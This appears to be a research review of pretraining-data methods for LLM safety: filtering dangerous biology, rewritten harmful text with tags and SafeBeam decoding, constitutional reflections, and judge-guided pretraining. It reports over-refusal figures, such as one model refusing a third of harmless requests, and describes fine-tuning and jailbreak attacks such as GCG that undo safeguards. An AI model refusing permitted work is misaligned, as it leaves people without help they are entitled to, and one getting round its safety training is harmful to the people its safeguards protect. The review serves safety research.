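The filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of technical words. The stricter version deletes all of them, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. In the milder version, a classifier checks the flagged documents during the final stage of training and restores those it classifies as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

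O'Brien and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions about relevant but fairly harmless biology. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Accuracy fell from 43% without filtering to 35% with the strict filter. Guessing would give 25%. When the model had to judge each answer separately, it did no better than chance. The team saw no decline in general ability outside biology.

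They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on research papers about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. The main defence in the comparison, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal state when a dangerous subject comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

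Rathi and Radford found a similar but smaller advantage for document filtering when they removed medical knowledge from models with 1.8 billion parameters. Restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as it did after a leading method for making a finished model forget. When they filtered out individual tokens instead, restoring it took 13 times as many tokens as it did after the forgetting method.

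Filtering has limits even here. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for instance from a web search. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such information. A filter can also miss relevant knowledge. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), a probe recovered some of this knowledge from the internal state of a filtered genetics model.

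### Why knowledge may differ from behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their results can be reconciled with those of Li and colleagues because models learn knowledge and propensities differently. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never reads them cannot easily work it out. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no precise information, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text, and a few examples may be enough to bring it out. On this view, a model may need to learn about toxicity to avoid being toxic, but it can avoid giving instructions for making a weapon without ever having learned them.

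To test this, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two existing chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, but much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of compliance. This fits the hypothesis, although they caution that results from such small models may not carry over to large ones. The biology models were also larger and had no chat training, so the type of content was not the only difference between the two experiments.

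The *International AI Safety Report 2025* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draw a similar distinction, but they summarise existing research and add no new tests.

Other results make the distinction less clear, because filtering does change behaviour in base models. It reduced toxic output in the experiments of Welbl and colleagues and of Longpre and colleagues, and when Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the corpus, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about how well the benefit survives later training and attacks. A result from image generation is consistent with this. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained on filtered images produced more unsafe pictures after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning images were all safe.

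Removing knowledge can also make a model harder to control. After Rathi and Radford's refusal training, the model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing only the medical tokens, rather than whole documents, avoided this problem, so the method of filtering matters as well as the type of content.

A direct test would remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus and dangerous biology from another, train a model on each, then give both models the same post-training and attacks. It should also include a model trained with added toxic text, because Li and colleagues did not test how easily fine-tuning could undo their corrections. The training data for their model with 10% toxic data included about two billion tokens from 4chan, and anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can turn the steering off.

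## Do the findings hold for larger models and for harmful requests?

Since 2025, researchers have found benefits from shaping pretraining text in models 11 to 24 times the size of those in the 2023 comparison by Korbak and colleagues. They mostly measured the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, called the attack success rate, rather than toxic wording. The benefits came mainly from adding text that demonstrates good behaviour. Removing harmful text did little by itself, and in one experiment it made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. The benefits also depended heavily on post-training, and the evidence conflicts on how well they persist after further fine-tuning.

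The best evidence on toxic wording in larger models comes from Prabhumoye and colleagues, whose plain-language labels lowered toxicity probability by 70% in a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 600 billion tokens, about 180 times as much text as in the 2023 comparison. They first had two automatic scorers rate each web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), and used the higher score because they preferred false alarms to missed harm.

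They then had language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite the harmful text. Text with a score of 1 to 3 became an explanation of why the content is harmful. For example, a web page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text with a score of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. The team also turned these dialogues into what they call moral education, which consists of articles about the ethics of each subject.

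In the last step, the team added a harmfulness tag, a special token that marks text as potentially unsafe. They inserted it into harmful text at random positions making up 5% of the text's length. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

### How the tag differs from a good or bad label

Conditional training puts a good or bad token before nearly every sentence. The harmfulness tag appears only inside harmful text, so there is no good token to start generation with. The developer instead detects harm in the model's output by checking the probability the model gives the tag as the next token.

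If every position in a harmful text has a 5% chance of containing the tag, a perfectly trained model would predict it with probability

$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) = 0.05 \times p(\text{harmful} \mid h)$$

where *h* is the text so far. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this probability. It is a version of beam search, which develops several possible answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

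1. Extend each unfinished answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each result, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable answers from the other half.

SafeBeam slows generation because the model has to process candidates it then discards. It also compares candidates only with each other, so if every candidate is harmful, half of them still pass.

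The detector could also weaken as an answer gets longer. A harmful text of 100 tokens has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of containing no tags. Suppose a text has a 90% chance of being harmful, judging by its words alone. After 100 tokens without a tag, a perfect model's estimate would fall to about 5%. A real model's estimate may not fall that far, and SafeBeam only needs to rank the candidates correctly, so the problem may be small in practice.

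### What happened after fine-tuning on maths

Maini and colleagues measured attack success at three stages. They tested the base models with the beginnings of harmful texts, because base models continue text rather than answer requests. They then fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions, including examples of refusals, and tested them on four standard sets of harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and repeated the test.

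| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction tuning with refusals | Near zero | Near zero |
| After further fine-tuning on maths | 38.8% | About 8.4% |

After ordinary safety fine-tuning, both models refused nearly everything (middle row), so a developer might think that pretraining makes no difference. The difference returned after fine-tuning on maths problems, which contain nothing harmful. One would expect this if safety fine-tuning only bypasses what a model learned in pretraining, as Lee and colleagues found for toxic language.

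The middle row is only approximate. Maini and colleagues also write that maths fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the standard model's attack success rate, which would put the earlier rate at about 10%. The final gap of 30 percentage points is large either way.

### Which parts of the recipe helped

The team added the parts of the recipe one at a time to separate their effects. The table gives attack success after fine-tuning on maths, and average accuracy on nine general benchmarks.

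| Training text | Attack success | General benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole corpus | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags | About 8% | not given |

Filtering alone raised attack success by five points. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. This explanation is plausible and fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against a willingness to comply. But the comparison is between two single training runs, so the five-point difference could also be chance.

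The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) applied Maini and colleagues' released classifier to another corpus, where it scored 23% of documents above 0. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, then rated 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5. It confirmed 2.7% of those scores and rated 61% of the documents as benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records.

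In the reported figures, the tags lowered attack success the most, by about 12 points, presumably together with SafeBeam, the only decoding method that uses them. Rewritten text lowered it by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain.

Much of the added text came from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so SafeLM may partly have learned to imitate Llama. A training run with the same amount of Llama's text on harmless subjects would help show whether it did.

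General ability hardly changed, although some of the benchmarks were too hard to show damage. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%, and all four models with published scores got between 18.8% and 20.9%. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7% with the full set of added text.

### Tags in pretraining or only in fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tags need to be present during pretraining. One model was pretrained with the tags, and another had standard pretraining followed by instruction tuning with tagged examples. After fine-tuning on maths, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and about 30% of the time against the second.

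This comparison has the same weakness as the 2023 fine-tuning comparison, because the model with tags in pretraining saw far more of them. That model also seems to have had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, since its score matches that of the full recipe. If so, it is fairer to compare how much the tags reduced attack success in each case. Tags in pretraining lowered it from 20% to about 8%, a relative fall of roughly 60%, while tags in fine-tuning lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%, or roughly 23%. Tagging in pretraining still had the larger effect, but by much less than the final rates of 8% and 30% suggest.

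### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues used the same recipe, model size and 600 billion tokens, but varied when the added text began. Three models trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, then switched to the full recipe. A fourth trained on safe text alone throughout.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. In top-k decoding, an ordinary method, the model picks each token at random from the *k* most likely ones, here ten. Sam and colleagues published the attack success rates only as plots, but they describe which start was safest:

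| Test | Top-k decoding | SafeBeam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for attacks (GCG) | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

It makes sense that SafeBeam works better with an early start, because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and these classifiers could most easily tell safe text from harmful text in the models that had tags from the start. However, those models were not the most resistant to GCG, the strongest attack in the comparison.

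To explain the top-k decoding result, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language before it learns about safety. The result could also be due to chance, because the error bars cover repeated sampling but apparently not repeated pretraining runs, which could differ by more.

Starting later also means training on less safety text. The model that started at 60% trained with the full recipe for only 240 billion tokens, yet with top-k decoding its base version was safer than that of the model that started at 0%. The amount of safety text therefore cannot be the only factor that affects safety.

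Every model in this experiment began training on safe text, so a late start delayed the good examples without first exposing the model to bad ones. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether models struggle to unlearn bad behaviour, the explanation Korbak and colleagues preferred for their own result.

With top-k decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, probably because its training data contained no refusals. A base model continues whatever text it is given, and the other three were trained on many dialogues in which a harmful request is politely refused. The comparison has no model trained on the unfiltered corpus, so it shows that filtering alone is worse than filtering plus good examples, but not that it is worse than no filtering.

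Sam and colleagues found no loss of general ability from an early start, and even a small gain:

| Start of the full recipe | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Most of the gain comes from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. This is weak evidence that rewriting harmful text preserves facts that filtering would delete, because in the experiments by Maini and colleagues, the model trained only on safe text did slightly better on TriviaQA (34.6%) than the ones trained with rewritten text (33.0 to 33.3%). All these scores are far higher than those in the table, although the models are the same size and had nearly the same training, so the two teams must have run the test differently. The safest conclusion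 is that the added text does no visible harm to general ability.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing too many requests. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Researchers usually measure it with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

Reports conflict on whether SafeLM over-refuses. Maini and colleagues tested it on 300 such requests and write that safety pretraining did not increase over-refusal and may have reduced it, but in their introduction they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal. Minder and colleagues tested the released model on two other sets of requests, and it refused 33.2% of them. Their own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%.

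Most of the excess seems to come from SafeLM's post-training. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's resistance to attacks may therefore have come from a general tendency to refuse requests.

Sam and colleagues tested everyday requests, which are easier. The models that started the full recipe early answered slightly more often with top-k decoding. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

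### Adding a commentary to the corpus

Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and added comments to them. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and autonomy. A language model then read part of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it based on these articles, averaging about 53 tokens. The team inserted the reflections into about 10% of the documents. Half of the annotated text scored 3 or more for harm, and the rest was a random sample of harmless text.

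A special token comes before each reflection, and the same token later introduces the assistant's answers in post-training. The idea is for the model to learn during pretraining how a particular character thinks, and to learn in post-training that it should play that character. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They compared five versions at each size:

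- the unmodified corpus
- a filtered corpus, in which the model reads harmful documents but does not learn to predict them
- reflections throughout pretraining
- the same reflections only in a final stage of pretraining
- reflections both throughout and in the final stage

All five versions had the same post-training. At both sizes, the three versions with reflections resisted attacks better than the unmodified and filtered versions. Over-refusal was similar across the five, so the improvement did not come from refusing requests indiscriminately.

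The team also tested the models' values with 678 multiple-choice questions about the constitution and with dilemmas in which one option was risky, such as deceiving someone. Here the effect of pretraining was almost invisible until after post-training. The figures are for the larger models, and guessing would give 25% on the constitution questions:

| | Unmodified corpus | Reflections throughout | Difference |
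| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution questions, base model | 49.3% | 52.1% | 2.8 points |
| Constitution questions, after post-training | 55.2% | 66.7% | 11.5 points |
| Fewer risky choices, base model | | | 2.8 points |
| Fewer risky choices, after post-training | | | 18.2 points |

A developer who tested only the base models would have concluded that the reflections achieved little. Toxicity studies that test only base models could likewise miss effects in either direction.

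Filtering made less difference than the reflections. Among the smaller models, the one trained on filtered text answered 30% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 26% for the one trained on the unmodified corpus and 37% for the one trained with reflections throughout. The filter covered only 5.5% of the text, and much of that was harmless text the classifier had flagged by mistake.

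In another run with a small model, the team kept the reflections but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents. This removed most of the benefit on the constitution questions and part of the benefit against attacks. If the result holds up, a model learns more from commentary on harmful text when it is also trained to predict that text. However, this was a single run, and most of its scores were close to chance.

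### Early or late, with the same reflections

Comparing a model that saw reflections throughout training with one that saw them only at the end comes closer to a fair test of timing than anything in the 2023 study, because both models learned to write the same reflections. The table shows the percentage-point advantage of including reflections throughout.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
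| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder constitution questions | 7 | 14 |
| Fewer risky choices | 4 | 19 |
| Resistance to attacks | None | None |

Training on the special text early in pretraining clearly helped with values, but the late version resisted harmful requests as well as the early one or slightly better. A developer who mainly wants refusals could therefore leave the special text until the end of pretraining.

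The late version also had an unusual final stage, which ran for about three times as many steps as normal and used only reflections. This is unlikely to explain its weaker values, because the version with reflections both throughout and at the end had the same final stage and did well on both tests of values.

### Post-training mattered more for attacks

Minder and colleagues' attack success rates are not comparable with those of Maini and colleagues. Minder and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of five answers is harmful, so a model that complies 5% of the time would have a success rate of about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The rate also depends on the type of attack. On average across the five larger models, plain harmful requests from one standard set succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request succeeded 45% of the time.

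In the study, the choice of post-training data affected attack success more than the choice of pretraining data. For the smaller models, the attack success rate was 13.9% to 19.4% when the post-training answers expressed the same character as the reflections, and 35.1% to 43.7% with the original answers from public datasets. Changing the post-training answers moved the rate by about 20 points, while the five pretraining versions differed by less than 10 points.

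The protection against attacks also disappeared easily. After Minder and colleagues trained the finished models further on 60,000 examples about chemistry, the success rate of undisguised harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models with reflections throughout pretraining had no clear advantage on these requests, but they kept their lead on the constitution questions and dilemmas.

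This conflicts with the finding that SafeLM's safety held up after fine-tuning on maths. The reason may be that SafeLM's pretraining data included refusals, whereas the reflections are comments on a text and contain no refusals. SafeBeam may also have helped, because it filters answers during generation, regardless of how fine-tuning has changed the model. Whatever the reason, when Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, attack success returned to about 2% for every model, including the one with standard pretraining.

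### A judge instead of fixed labels

In all these methods, the developer prepares the text before training begins. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, instead have a judge score the model's own writing during pretraining. They call this self-improving pretraining. In the main safety experiment, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a passage from the corpus and set aside its next 128 tokens.
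2. Have the model write 16 continuations of its own.
3. Have a judge, a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, rate these and the original continuation for safety and quality.
4. Train the model with DPO to prefer the highest-rated continuation to the lowest-rated one.

The passage itself can stay unsafe, so the model practises steering away from harmful text. A filtered corpus gives it no such practice.

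Tan and colleagues applied this to an already pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. If the score is the percentage of safe outputs, the unsafe share fell by about 60%, from 23.1% to 8.9%. Ordinary further training left the score almost unchanged, at 75.5 after training on the same unsafe web text and 77.0 after training on a cleaner corpus.

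This score combines results on RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen, unsafe web text and two sets of requests, with a language model judging whether each output is safe. It is not an attack success rate or a toxicity score from Perspective or Detoxify. The requests include harmless ones, but refusing those still counts as safe, so the score does not measure over-refusal.

The team also trained the same kind of model from scratch using simpler versions of the method. The quality column shows how often a judge preferred the model's continuation of ordinary text to the original Llama 2 model's.

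| Training from scratch | Safety score | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original continuations | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Rewritten continuations, no judge | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Judge chooses between original and rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3% |
| Judge chooses between the model's own text and the rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting accounted for 11.5 of the 12.3 points of safety gain here, while the judge mainly improved quality. A fixed set of rewritten text, which was a large part of SafeLM's recipe, might be enough for safety alone.

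The table also shows a weakness of safety scores. Text that makes little sense is rarely harmful, so a model that writes badly can still score well. The model trained on original continuations scored 85.2 for safety, compared with 76.9 for the finished Llama 2 model, although its writing was far worse. In another test, a model trained on its own output without a judge ended up producing meaningless sequences of words and symbols, which counted as safe.

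Korbak and colleagues had hoped to avoid this kind of problem by not maximising a score. Tan and colleagues reduce the risk by rewarding quality as well as safety. They also use a different, much larger model for the final test than for training, so the two models are less likely to miss the same flaws.

This method takes a lot of computation because the judge compares all 17 continuations with each other for quality, which makes 136 pairs for every 128 tokens of training text. The scores can't be reused for the next model because its continuations will be different.

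### Frontier models and a repeat of the 2023 comparison

Tice and colleagues used larger models in *Alignment Pretraining*, but they changed how the corpus portrays AI systems rather than how much toxic text it contains. Misaligned choices fell, which supports the general idea of shaping behaviour in pretraining but doesn't show that the same would work for insults or harmful requests.

None of these studies tested a model of frontier size. Reflection's Beam has about 167 times as many parameters as the largest model trained with reflections, and was trained on 48 times as much text. Minder and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results hold at frontier scale. Their gains on values were greater at the larger of two sizes, but the larger model was also trained on more text, so we can't tell whether model size or the amount of text mattered. Their gains against attacks were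 about the same at both sizes.

These teams mainly used supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, whereas large developers also use a lot of reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues do not know whether the effects of their reflections would persist after reinforcement learning.

None of the studies repeats the 2023 comparison using the same toxicity scores and objectives for pretraining as for fine-tuning, either. Maini and colleagues compared tags in pretraining with tags in fine-tuning, but apparently also changed the rest of the corpus. Minder and colleagues matched the reflections, but compared early with late pretraining. Tan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary pretraining and with training on rewritten text.

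Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to such a repeat. Minder and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in about 790 GPU-hours, or ten hours on 80 GPUs. At that rate, pretraining one model of this size with each of the six objectives from 2023 would take about 4,700 GPU-hours, less than their single run with 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the models and having people rate toxicity would add to the work.
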